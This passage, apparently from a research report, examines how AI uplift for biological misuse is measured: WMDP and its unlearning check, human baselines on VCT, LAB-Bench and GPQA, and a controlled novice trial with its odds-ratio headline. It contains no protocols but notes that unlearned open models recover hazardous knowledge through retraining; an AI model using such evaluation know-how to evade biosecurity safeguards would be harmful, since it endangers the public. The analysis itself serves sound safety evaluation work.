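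OpenAI also filtered the training data of an open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to company documentation quoted in Fortune (2025). This filtering achieves very little if a model adds nothing by repeating what is already in public text. But it doesn't prove that OpenAI expects a large uplift, because a company might filter as an inexpensive precaution or to avoid the embarrassment of a model that recites dangerous text.

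The conversations aren't strong evidence of uplift for novices either. Experts wrote the requests and could tell which parts of the replies were right. Transformer notes that language models can write protocols and solve problems for people who know what to ask for. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read the transcripts for the Times, thought the ones with logistical detail could help skilled biologists refine a plan. That would also be uplift, but the argument about motivated novices doesn't cover skilled biologists.

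Götting's "probably failing" is a prediction about people with search engines, which researchers can test by giving novices a browser and a set of questions. They can also write questions that are hard to answer by searching, as Li and colleagues recommended for future tests.

### Harmless questions as indicators

A good defence of WMDP against the argument from public sources is that its questions can be harmless and easy to look up and still indicate how much a model knows about more dangerous material. Someone who can explain from memory why butter layers make dough rise and how to fold puff pastry probably knows a lot about croissants. These can be good questions for finding out who can bake, even though any cookbook explains puff pastry.

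This is how Li and colleagues intended the test to work. On this reading, it doesn't matter much that a novice could look up the answer to a particular WMDP question, because an attacker wouldn't use that answer.

Even if a high score indicates that a model also has the more dangerous knowledge, the defence does not show whether a person could find that knowledge without the model. It may be harder to find than the answers to the public questions, or it may be in the same journals.

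The defence also creates a problem for internet-only baselines. People and models seldom learn isolated facts, so answering a question from memory indicates much wider knowledge than looking up the answer does. A novice who finds the folding instructions for puff pastry has learned about puff pastry, but may be no closer to the secret recipe. If novices with a search engine scored 90% on WMDP, that would show that its answers are easy to find, but not that the dangerous knowledge is. A model and a novice with the same score might differ greatly in what else they could answer.

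### The check against private questions

The defence depends on whether scores on harmless questions track scores on dangerous ones. Li and colleagues tested this by giving Zephyr-7B both the public questions and the 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, before and after unlearning. The model's accuracy on the public questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its accuracy on the private ones was similar both times. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

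How much this shows depends on what the unlearning did to the model. The method, called RMU, retrains the model to minimise

*L* = E‖*M*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² + *α* E‖*M*(*s*) − *M*₀(*s*)‖²

Here *M*(*t*) is the model's internal activity as it reads text *t* from the biology papers, and **u** is a fixed random direction. The first term is smallest when everything in those papers produces the same meaningless activity, *c***u**, where *c* sets its strength. The second term keeps the activity on ordinary text *s*, taken from Wikipedia, close to that of the original model, *M*₀, and *α* sets the weight of this term. RMU therefore disrupts the model's handling of text that resembles the biology papers, whether or not that text is dangerous.

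Unlearning also disrupted a good deal of harmless biology. The paper gives detailed results for CUT, as the group's unlearning method was first called. After CUT, Zephyr-7B's score on a standard virology exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its college biology score fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%, and its WMDP chemistry score from 44.2% to 40.5%. So the damage was concentrated in virology and related subjects.

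The virology result weakens the case for WMDP as a proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. Unlearning lowered scores on both the public questions and a general virology exam unrelated to weapons, so by the same reasoning the exam would be a proxy too. The private questions came from the same project and covered the same field as the public ones. A method that disrupts knowledge of the whole field would lower scores on the private questions even if knowing the public answers had no special connection with knowing the private ones.

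The check is good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that RMU removes more than the facts in the published test, which someone using WMDP to develop unlearning methods needs to know. Li and colleagues changed the model deliberately and did not aim the method at the private questions, yet the score on those questions fell along with the public score.

It is weaker evidence about comparisons between models, because two measurements of a single model always lie on a line. The private set has only 122 questions, which also gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way at these scores, so a fair-sized difference is possible even where the results are described as "similar". A stronger check would be to score many models on both sets, without unlearning, and see whether those that do better on one also do better on the other.

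Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the public questions, which is equivalent to having learned roughly half the answers after correction for guessing. Its similar score on the private questions suggests that a small open model had already learned about half of the facts that experts considered too sensitive to include. It must have learned them from its training text, much of which was probably public, so the private questions may be more dangerous than the public ones but no more secret. The check can't show whether their answers are harder for a person to find, because nobody searched for them.

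OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity content out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In Meta's tests, the model still scored 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions, while the best model in the comparison scored 86.4%. The filter may have left in much of the hazardous content. Or it may have removed the most dangerous text and left the background knowledge that WMDP tests, in which case the score overstates the model's knowledge of weapons. There is no way to tell which happened without an unfiltered version of the same model.

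### Low scores and high scores

Li and colleagues recognised from the start that WMDP is more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it, because background knowledge is necessary but far from sufficient for giving dangerous help.

A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 20% of models could give dangerous help, that 95% of those would pass the test, and that 70% of the others would pass it too. A pass then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 25%, while a fail lowers it to 4%. A pass is weaker evidence of danger when a larger share of harmless models also pass, and current models pass easily.

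A high score may not reflect understanding. Li and colleagues warn that a model that has memorised a fact may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands the idea behind it. They think memorisation may be especially common in the biology results, because so many of the questions came from open-access papers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, describes the biology set as "known to be gameable", meaning that a model can sometimes pick the right option from patterns in how the choices are written.

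Models can also have similar recall but differ in other ways. In the assessment of Amazon's Nova Premier, the model scored 84% on WMDP's biology questions and 66% on its chemistry questions, only 2 and 3 points above Nova Pro, another Amazon model. The gap was wider on two tests that required more knowledge of procedures. Reflection AI similarly cautions that differences in WMDP chemistry scores don't directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemicals.

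Low scores are also limited as evidence of safety, especially after unlearning. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety. When they retrained an unlearned open model, Mistral-7B, on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try the same retraining. A low closed-book score is also less informative for a model that can search the web, since the model may find information it hasn't memorized.

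Li and colleagues suggest using a WMDP score above some threshold to trigger fuller evaluation, such as having biosecurity experts probe the model. This suits a test on which a high score means little by itself. But when nearly every new model scores above the threshold, it no longer helps to decide which models need fuller evaluation.

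## Human scores with and without internet access

Several research groups have given their test questions to people as well as to models, and they call the people's average score a human baseline. They usually collect it separately from any trial, by paying people to answer the questions without a model, and then compare it with the score of a model working alone.

One premise of the argument from public sources is that a motivated person can find what others have published. A baseline from people with a browser tests that premise. It also provides *S*(*B*) in the uplift formula, but not *S*(*B* + *M*), because nobody in the group uses the model.

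### Novices and experts, closed-book and open-book

Human scores may come from novices or experts, with or without internet access. A model's lead over the humans means something different in each of these four cases.

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | The model knows more than an untrained person remembers, which is also true of a textbook. | The model may help someone who would otherwise have to search. |
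| **Expert** | The model has broad recall, but a search engine might serve just as well. | The model supplies answers that even trained people don't easily find by searching. |

Of the four groups, open-book experts should score highest, since training and sources both help, and closed-book novices lowest. A model that beats open-book experts would almost certainly beat the other three groups too. Either closed-book experts or open-book novices may score higher, depending on the questions. A novice with a browser will do better on boiling points than a chemist who doesn't remember them, while an experienced chemist working from memory will probably do better at explaining why a reaction keeps failing. So a model can outscore closed-book experts and still score below open-book novices.

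A model's lead over open-book novices comes closest to measuring uplift. The lead is the model's own score minus *S*(*B*), so it equals uplift only if a person using the model gets the same score as the model, for example by copying every answer.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say in their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, that expert baselines are usually the most useful kind because people often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence. They add that human performance is a steadier comparison point than the scores of the best recent models, which keep rising.

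These are good reasons if the aim is to judge a model's competence. But OpenAI's "High" threshold is about novices, and an expert baseline understates a model's lead over them. On VCT, for instance, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% and experts 22.2%, so a model's lead over novices is about 17 points larger than its lead over experts. An expert baseline is still a cautious substitute when nobody has tested novices, because novices are unlikely to do better than experts with the same sources.

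### GPQA and LAB-Bench

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is an early example of a test given to non-experts with full web access. It has 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists, and none are about weapons. The non-experts were highly skilled people trained in other sciences, and they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. They scored 34%, the best system built on GPT-4 scored 39%, and experts in the question's own field scored 65%.

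After the usual correction for guessing, the 34% that capable outsiders scored with half an hour of searching is equivalent to knowing about 12% of the answers, and 65% is equivalent to knowing about 53%. The outsiders' score counts against the premise that a motivated novice can find whatever is in print, at least within half an hour and for questions that specialists wrote to be difficult. It doesn't show how the same people would do with a week, or on questions that weren't written to be difficult.

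LAB-Bench, which Laurent and colleagues released in 2024, compares models with biology researchers on more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Many cover practical research tasks, such as interpreting figures, looking things up in databases and working with DNA and protein sequences. An open-book test of these tasks has to include specialist software as well as a browser. Biologists normally edit DNA sequences with dedicated software, and doing it by hand is slow and error-prone. Withholding the software would lower the human score and inflate the model's lead, while giving it only to the people would have the opposite effect.

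### Writing questions that resist searching

People's open-book scores depend heavily on how the test writers chose the questions. Some writers use several methods to try to make questions that people can't answer by searching.

One way to make a test harder to search is to give each question to skilled searchers and drop the ones they answer correctly. GPQA's most widely used subset, Diamond, keeps only questions that the experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. This works, but it also artificially lowers the searchers' score. Suppose three people guess blindly on four-choice questions, and the test writers keep each question that at most one of them got right. The guessers' average on the remaining questions is about 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though those questions are no harder to look up than the ones dropped. To measure how hard a filtered test is,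 the writers need a separate group of searchers who took no part in the filtering.

Another way is to choose subjects that people rarely write about. VCT's questions, for example, are about troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In baking, anyone can look up the temperature at which yeast dies. A search-resistant question might describe a loaf with a gummy layer above the base, list the flour, proving times and oven temperature, and ask which of six changes would help. No page has that combination of details, but someone who has baked many failed loaves may see the answer at once.

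Images make searching even harder, because someone looking at a photograph of a failed experiment has no obvious phrase to type. In the 2026 edition of VCT, 172 of the 279 questions require an image.

Li and colleagues suggested two improvements for tests that come after WMDP. Question writers could use strategies like GPQA's to make questions difficult to search, or they could draw on scientific papers published after a model's training data ended. A model that relies on memory can't draw on a new paper, but a person with a browser may find it in a minute, so the second kind of test would favor people who can search over closed-book models.

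A test also stops being search-resistant if its questions and answers leak online, because someone who finds the answers can score well however hard the science is to find. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that a few participants found questions from LAB-Bench and from Humanity's Last Exam, another public test, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. For LAB-Bench, where people could find very few of the questions, they asked participants not to look at the answers.

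Questions whose answers are hard to find online are also harder to check. Reviewers can look up an answer that is in a textbook, but for one that comes from laboratory experience they have to rely on other experts, who may disagree. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose how they handled such cases, for example by excluding questions on which the reviewers could not agree.

A more basic objection to using these tests as evidence of danger is that writers select the questions because searching fails on them, so a low open-book score is partly built in. Such a test shows that some relevant knowledge is hard to find, but not how much. Suppose that 80% of what a project requires is easy to look up and 20% is not, and that a person with a browser gets 90% of the easy part and 5% of the hard part. That person scores 73% overall. A model that gets 90% of the easy part and 52% of the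 hard part scores about 82%. The model leads by 47 points on a test made only of hard questions, but by about 9 points on the whole project.

However, the hard part may be what stops people. If the project fails without it, a test of only the hard questions comes closer to measuring the obstacle than the 9-point average does. This is a strong argument for troubleshooting questions in particular, since a failed experiment is a common point for an untrained person to give up. The argument assumes that the test writers picked the obstacles a real project would meet, which a human baseline can't confirm.

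### The expert baseline on VCT

VCT's makers compared models with virologists who had internet access, and the virologists averaged about 22%. Zhang and colleagues use expert baselines for VCT, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. They report that the experts had not seen the questions, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. On the other two tests, the experts averaged 31.0% and 32.5%.

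Exact-match marking partly explains why specialists who could look things up averaged only 22%. If errors are independent and each question has five statements, a score of 22% corresponds to judging about 74% of individual statements correctly, and the model's 52% corresponds to about 88%. The 30-point gap in test scores is then a 14-point gap in accuracy on individual statements.

Specialists disagree with the answer key nearly four times out of five, but the models' scores make it less likely that the key records its writers' habits instead of facts about virology. Models that had no part in writing the key match it exactly about half the time, which would hardly happen if the answers were arbitrary. Some of that agreement could come from patterns in how people word true and false statements, or from questions that leaked into training data, so the scores don't show that every item is correct.

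The experts answered questions from their own sub-areas, which raises the human score. On a test with equal numbers of questions on bread and pastry, a bread baker might get 40% on bread and 10% on pastry, and a pastry chef the reverse. Their average is 40% if each answers only their own half and 25% if both answer everything. A model that scores 35% on each half would be 5 points below the first average and 10 points above the second.

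Matching therefore lowers the model's apparent advantage, so any remaining lead is more impressive. Matching also hides the model's breadth. No single virologist has specialist knowledge of every sub-area, and an attacker who managed to recruit one would get only one specialty. A model that performs as well as the specialists in each area is closer in breadth to a whole department.

A few experts can also score well above the average. The VCT team compared the best model of early 2025 with each virologist individually. Zhang and colleagues cite the finding that the model beat 94% of them, even within their own specialties, which means about one in 17 did as well as the model or better.

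### Current models beside the experts

Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models in 2026 on four tests that have expert reference scores. The models worked closed-book.

| Test | Questions used | Highest model score | Beam | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only part | 107 | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 61% (Beam) | 61% | 31% |
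| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% | 14% |

The best model scores about 1.8 to 3.4 times the expert reference. All 13 models beat that reference on the human-pathogen and molecular biology tests, where the lowest model scores are 48.3% and 43.2%, respectively. For the tests whose experts could search, this is the most demanding comparison in the grid, because the models outscored them without searching.

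The four references are different kinds of number. The 21.1% is the experts' score on the same text-only part of VCT that the models took. SecureBio's 31% and 33% are higher than the median score of experts who answered questions matched to their expertise, so the models lead a median expert by somewhat more than the table shows. The 14% for World-Class Biology, which asks for free-form answers about research scenarios, is also higher than the average score of the PhD biologists who took it.

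Reflection AI did not test the models on VCT's image questions. If models read photographs of experiments less well than text, Beam would score below 52% on the complete test. Experts seem to have done about equally well with and without the image questions. They scored 22.2% on VCT in Zhang and colleagues' study and 21.1% on the text-only part, though the two figures may come from different editions.

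xAI's figure of 67.4% for Grok 4.6, a hosted model, would be about three times the expert average if xAI used a comparable set of questions.

Human reference scores change little while model scores rise. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which mostly used models from 2025, standalone models averaged 41.1% on the human-pathogen test. Every open-weight model that Reflection AI tested in 2026 scored above that average.

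Beam's VCT score is based on 107 questions, and the choice of questions gives it a margin of error of about 9 points either way. That is too small to explain its 31-point lead, which is good evidence that the models have practical virology knowledge that specialists don't quickly recall or find.

### The missing human score for WMDP

Li and colleagues reported no human score for WMDP, from novices or experts, with or without internet access. In their unlearning experiments, they used as reference points 25%, the score expected from guessing, and GPT-4's score, which they treated as an upper bound.

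Nobody had measured what a novice scores, even though an early version of Li and colleagues' unlearning method was meant to push a model towards "a novice-like level of hazardous knowledge". That version worked by computing the difference between the model's internal activity when it was told that it was a novice in a subject and when it was told that it was an expert. Li and colleagues judged the method by how close it brought the model to random accuracy, which would be the right target only if novices know nothing that helps them on a four-choice question.

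Without a human score for comparison, a model's 90% on WMDP doesn't show that it outperforms anyone in the grid. People with internet access might do very well on WMDP, or as badly as the non-experts who took GPQA.

An expert baseline would also help explain why models have stopped improving. McCaslin and colleagues quote a 2025 analysis by Lennart Justen, which found that scores on several biology tests, including WMDP's, levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign that the tests were saturated and contained errors. If experts with plenty of time also stalled at about 90%, and rejected the official answer on the same questions as the models, the last 10% would probably be mistakes in the answer key. If the experts scored 99%, the models would still have room to improve.

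### Choices that raise or lower a human baseline

Two research groups could give the same test to equally able people and get quite different baselines. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard draws on recommendations on human baselines that Wei and colleagues published in 2025. Under the standard, a developer that uses a human baseline must report at least the number of participants, their qualifications and their scores. For full credit, it must also describe how it recruited them and how uncertain the result is. The standard also calls for a description of how the researchers got people to perform at their best, as it does for models.

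A short time limit lowers the human score and raises the model's apparent advantage. Experts on VCT had at most half an hour per question, which is plenty for recalling a fact but not for reading several papers. It is uncertain how much more time would help. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices who had only the internet hardly improved as they kept working. Experts might make better use of an extra hour, but they would have to more than double their score of 21.1% to match Beam.

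It isn't obvious what an equal amount of time would be for a model. Reflection AI let each model produce up to 65,536 tokens per question, far more text than a person could write in 30 minutes, but the model may need only a few minutes to generate it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes two ways of testing people on software tasks. On one set of tasks, people had to reach a threshold score, which measured how long they needed. On another set, called RE-Bench, they were told to score as high as they could in eight hours, which measured how well they did in a fixed time. A baseline for hazardous-knowledge tests could use the threshold design to measure how much time a model saves.

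People who earn a bonus for correct answers have a reason to keep searching after the first page of results, so bonuses should raise the human score and reduce the model's lead compared with flat hourly pay. But a bonus also gives people a reason to consult a chatbot secretly, which would raise the score too and make it useless as an internet-only baseline. Zhang and colleagues relied on this reasoning in their trial. Most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour without performance incentives, so they had little to gain by cheating, but they also had little to gain by trying very hard.

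Someone who knows how to use a research database, follow citations and read a methods section will find more than someone who types the question into a search engine. Recruiting people without these skills lowers the human baseline and makes the model look better by comparison. An hour of training before the test might remove much of the difference, and a determined attacker could presumably get the same practice.

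Paywalls have the same effect. A participant who finds the right paper but can't open it will probably get the question wrong, while a model may have learned the same fact from another text that quotes the paper. University subscriptions would raise the human score and shrink the model's lead. Whether it is fairer to provide them depends on whom the participant represents. A novice working from home may well have no subscriptions, whereas a professional virologist usually has them. Paywalls should matter less on WMDP because many of its biology questions came from open-access papers.

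If people can use AI during the baseline, their scores rise and the model's lead shrinks for a reason unrelated to searching. The RE-Bench participants had access to AI tools, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that their scores may be too high as a result. The VCT rules forbid language models, which avoids this problem if the experts obeyed the rules and didn't read AI summaries in their search results.

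McCaslin and colleagues point out that "expert" is open to interpretation and can include people whose expertise has little to do with the threat. Plant biologists would probably score lower on VCT than virologists, which would make the model's lead over "experts" look larger. Recruitment can distort the result in either direction, because people from one strong laboratory may all know the same unusual technique or all lack it. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to disclose features of recruitment that are likely to bias the sample.

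**Sample size.** A small group makes the baseline noisy but doesn't bias it up or down. If experts' individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten experts has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the average of forty has a margin of about 5. Wei and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many experts are needed. With the same standard deviation, and treating the model's score as exact, researchers need about 20 experts for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference and more than 70 for a 5-point difference. Small groups are a problem mainly when the model and the experts have similar scores, and much less so when the model has twice the experts' score.

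**Shortened or altered tests.** At 30 minutes a question, 100 questions would take one person 50 hours, so researchers often give each person only some of them. This is harmless if the parts together represent the whole test. Otherwise, people may get easier or harder questions than the model does, which makes the model's lead look smaller or larger than it is. Researchers also design these tests for models, and people will score lower than they should if they have to struggle with a badly laid-out form or don't realise that partly correct answers earn nothing.

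LAB-Bench lets test-takers decline a question by choosing an option for insufficient information. It reports accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), precision (the share of attempted questions answered correctly) and coverage (the share of questions attempted). If a biologist attempts 6 out of 10 questions and gets 5 right, their accuracy is 50%, their precision 83% and their coverage 60%. A model that attempts all 10 and gets 7 right scores 70% on both accuracy and precision, so it leads the biologist by 20 points on accuracy but trails by 13 on precision.

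Letting people skip questions raises the model's apparent advantage if skipped questions count as wrong, because cautious people lose points they might have earned by guessing. It lowers the advantage if skipped questions don't count, because people drop the ones they would probably have missed. Accuracy on the questions people choose to answer arguably matters more in a laboratory, where someone who knows what they don't know can check before wasting a month on a wrong answer.

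Models also skip questions when they refuse to answer. Beam refused 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, and its score rises from 37.9% to 39.8% without those questions. On VCT and the two other exact-match tests, Reflection AI marked as wrong every response that didn't match the key and did not count refusals separately. Any refusals there would make the models' lead over the experts look smaller than it is.

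## A controlled trial of novices on benchmark questions

To measure uplift, researchers also have to test similar people who have access to a model. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, published such a trial in February 2026. Novices worked on biology questions relevant to misuse, either with several AI models or with the internet alone. The novices with models did much better on most of the tests.

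### Participants, tests and models

The trial had 57 participants in two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, took six written tests over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet from one question to the next, so each person's ability affected both averages. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. They did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without models.

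All 57 participants counted as novices because they reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. This wasn't quite true of one person in the internet-only condition, who wrote of drawing on "my past wet lab work".

| Test suite | What people had to do | Questions or tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Select every true statement | 60 | 1.5 hours |
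| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Select every true statement | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Select every true statement | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Choose one option | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Write short answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Give one answer | 18 | 4 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Write code for biology tasks | 3 | 5 hours |
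| Long-form virology | Complete a six-part design exercise | 1 | 13 hours |

Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best guess and rated their confidence in it. They stopped when the time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

People in the AI condition could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. They sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could also send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, and did so on 37.5% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 after it came out halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

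The trial therefore measures what a set of 2025 models together added to web search, and can't isolate what any single release added. McCaslin and colleagues point out that access to several models may itself raise scores, because people can use one to check another. A real attacker could also check models against each other in this way.

### AI summaries in the control group's searches

Zhang and colleagues wanted the internet-only group to search without any AI, which has become difficult because Google often shows AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which covered 24,000 queries across 243 countries, found that these summaries had spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. The share of the study's Covid queries answered by AI rose from 1% to over 66% in the same period, so someone searching for information on viruses is quite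 likely to see one.

People may also break the rule without noticing. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion users, who may not realise that a model wrote the answers.

Zhang and colleagues had the internet-only group use Google's "Web" tab, which lists links without a summary, but participants had to remember to select it. The study's platform logged every call to the models it hosted, but not what participants read on search pages or in chatbots elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of models off the platform.

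Other researchers have used firmer methods to control access to AI. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants worked on supplied laptops and phones, and firewalls blocked AI summaries and chatbot websites. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes a 2026 experiment on web traffic in which a browser extension controlled whether people saw AI summaries. McCaslin and colleagues accept that researchers usually can't prevent every breach, and ask them to report what they did to limit breaches.

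Any AI help that reached the internet-only group would have made the uplift look smaller. On VCT the effect can't have been large, because that group answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly. Even if the group would have answered none correctly without AI, the uplift would rise only from 22.6 to 27.7 percentage points.

### Scores by test

The table gives the results for two of the exact-match tests, one of the three ABC-Bench tasks and the long-form virology exercise.

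| Test | Internet only | With models | Uplift in points | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 | 33% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | none |

The uplift on the first two tests is too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues list two participants for each question on these tests. If one answered in each condition, each VCT score is based on about 60 answers, and the margin of error on the 22.6-point difference is about ±13 points. For the human-pathogen test, the margin is about ±18 points. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because the same ten people gave all the answers.

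The comparison with experts is much less secure. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, including VCT and the human-pathogen test. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the experts scored higher, at 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The gaps on these three exact-match tests are between 5 and 10 points, while the margin of error on the novices' scores alone is between 11 and 15. A safer conclusion is that novices with models scored in the same range as experts.

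The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times the experts' limit, but the experts answered questions matched to their specialties.

#### Comparison with chance

The internet-only novices may have done no better on VCT than random guessing. The exact-match questions had four to ten statements each, so guessing would score between 0.1% and 6.3%, depending on the mix of question lengths. The novices' 5.1% falls inside that range. Their 10.4% on the human-pathogen test is above it, but with about 40 answers the margin of error is more than 9 points, so luck may account for much of that score.

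Exact-match marking can hide partial knowledge, but the internet-only group seems to have had little. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, a score of 5.1% would mean judging about 55% of statements correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A score of 27.7% would mean judging about 77% correctly. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections people would have had to add or remove to reach the right answer. By that measure too, people with models were closer at every checkpoint on all three exact-match tests.

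On LAB-Bench, novices with AI models scored 42.2%. If each question had four options, that score is equivalent to knowing about 23% of the answers and guessing the rest. Guessing almost never succeeds on coding tasks, so the 16.7% that novices scored without AI on the DNA fragment task reflects some real success.

Participants' notes help to explain the low internet-only scores. One person taking the human-pathogen test found the available resources "far too complex for me to understand". Another, working on VCT, had no background knowledge to suggest where the problem was and had to start sifting through papers. These failures to understand and find published work are evidence against the premise that a motivated novice can use whatever is in print. But many of the questions were hard to answer by searching, and the trial didn't include an easily searched test such as WMDP.

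#### The coding tasks

ABC-Bench tests whether people or models can write software for laboratory biology. In the fragment task, they design short pieces of DNA that fit together into a longer sequence. The two scores, 16.7% and 77.8%, match one success among six people and seven among nine, which would add up to the 15 people listed for the task. If so, one person's result would move a group's average by 11 to 17 points, but a gap this wide would still arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

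The expert figure of 33% comes from Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*. They gave the tasks to people with a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, who had five hours per task and couldn't use AI. They corrected simple syntax errors in the experts' code before marking it, which helps the experts in any comparison with the novices.

Models also significantly helped novices with the second coding task, programming a laboratory robot. Every novice in both groups scored zero on the third, which concerns the screening that DNA suppliers carry out, although the experts averaged 22%. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models working alone, which did best on the two tasks that draw on published methods and worst on the screening task, which has no published method. This counts against the argument from public sources, that models add little where the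 knowledge is already in print, because in these coding tasks they helped novices most where published methods existed.

### The odds ratio behind "4.16 times more accurate"

The paper's headline figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that accuracy quadrupled. Yet the paper and its conference listing describe novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" than those without. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary that otherwise summarises the trial fairly, rounds this to "roughly 4x more accurate".

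The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If *p*₀ is accuracy without models and *p*₁ is accuracy with them, the odds ratio is

OR = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]

After statistical adjustment, Zhang and colleagues estimate that models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The same change can be described in three ways:

- as a difference, 17 − 5 = 12 percentage points;
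- as a ratio of accuracies, 17/5 = 3.4;
- as an odds ratio, (0.17/0.83) ÷ (0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.9.

Rounding can explain the remaining gap between 3.9 and 4.16. For example, a rise from 4.8% to 17.3% gives an odds ratio of about 4.15.

Odds ratios are a normal way to analyse right and wrong answers. An odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio of the two accuracies when both are low, but the difference grows as accuracy rises. The table applies an odds ratio of 4.16 to three starting accuracies.

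| Accuracy without models | Accuracy with models | Gain in points | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 13 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 58% | 33 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 81% | 31 | 1.6 |

A reader who took the headline literally would multiply a 25% baseline by 4.16 and get 104%. Some readers will also take "4.16 times more" to mean 5.16 times as much.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post that its author drafted with AI help, makes the more basic objection that a large multiplier distracts from low absolute accuracy. The post isn't an authoritative source, but its arithmetic is right. At 17% accuracy, people with models still got five out of six answers wrong. They also had trouble telling which answers were wrong. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%.

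The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. From a baseline accuracy of 5%, that corresponds to an accuracy with models of between about 12% and 27%. Even the low end is more than double the baseline, so the finding that models helped holds whether it is expressed as an odds ratio or in percentages.

The uplift varied too much from test to test for any single figure to describe the trial well. The ratio of accuracies was 5.4 on VCT and 4.0 on the human-pathogen test, but the gain in percentage points was larger on the human-pathogen test. There was no gain on the long-form virology exercise.

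### People using models and models alone

Novices using models often scored lower than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3% and the models alone scored 49.2%, so assuming that novices would copy the models' answers would have overestimated their score by about 24 points. On LAB-Bench, novices using models scored 42.2% and the models alone scored 60.5%. On the human-pathogen test, the scores were nearly equal, at 41.3% for novices using models and an average of 41.1% for the models alone.

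Copying the models' answers seems to have been roughly the right strategy, since Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. About 80% of the participants with models asked them directly for an answer at least once, but 83% also tried to check what they were told, and about half expressed doubt when comparing answers from different models. Checking is sensible, but it is hard for someone with no training in the subject. One participant reported having to look elsewhere for an answer after two models contradicted each other on a VCT question.

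It's unclear whether the trial overstates or understates what a typical novice would gain. Some participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, which probably helped them. But researchers interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues said that people in such studies often use AI less than expected, and some studies provide training beforehand.

Models have also improved since the trial. Liu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of its runs on the fragment task but scored 100% on the rest. A novice who copied those answers would score above the trial's 77.8%.

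Humanity's Last Exam appears to be an exception. People with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone and 10.7% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin. The test used 18 questions, and five correct answers would give 27.8%, so the margin of error is about 21 points. It is also one of two tests whose questions some participants found online.

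### The long-form virology task

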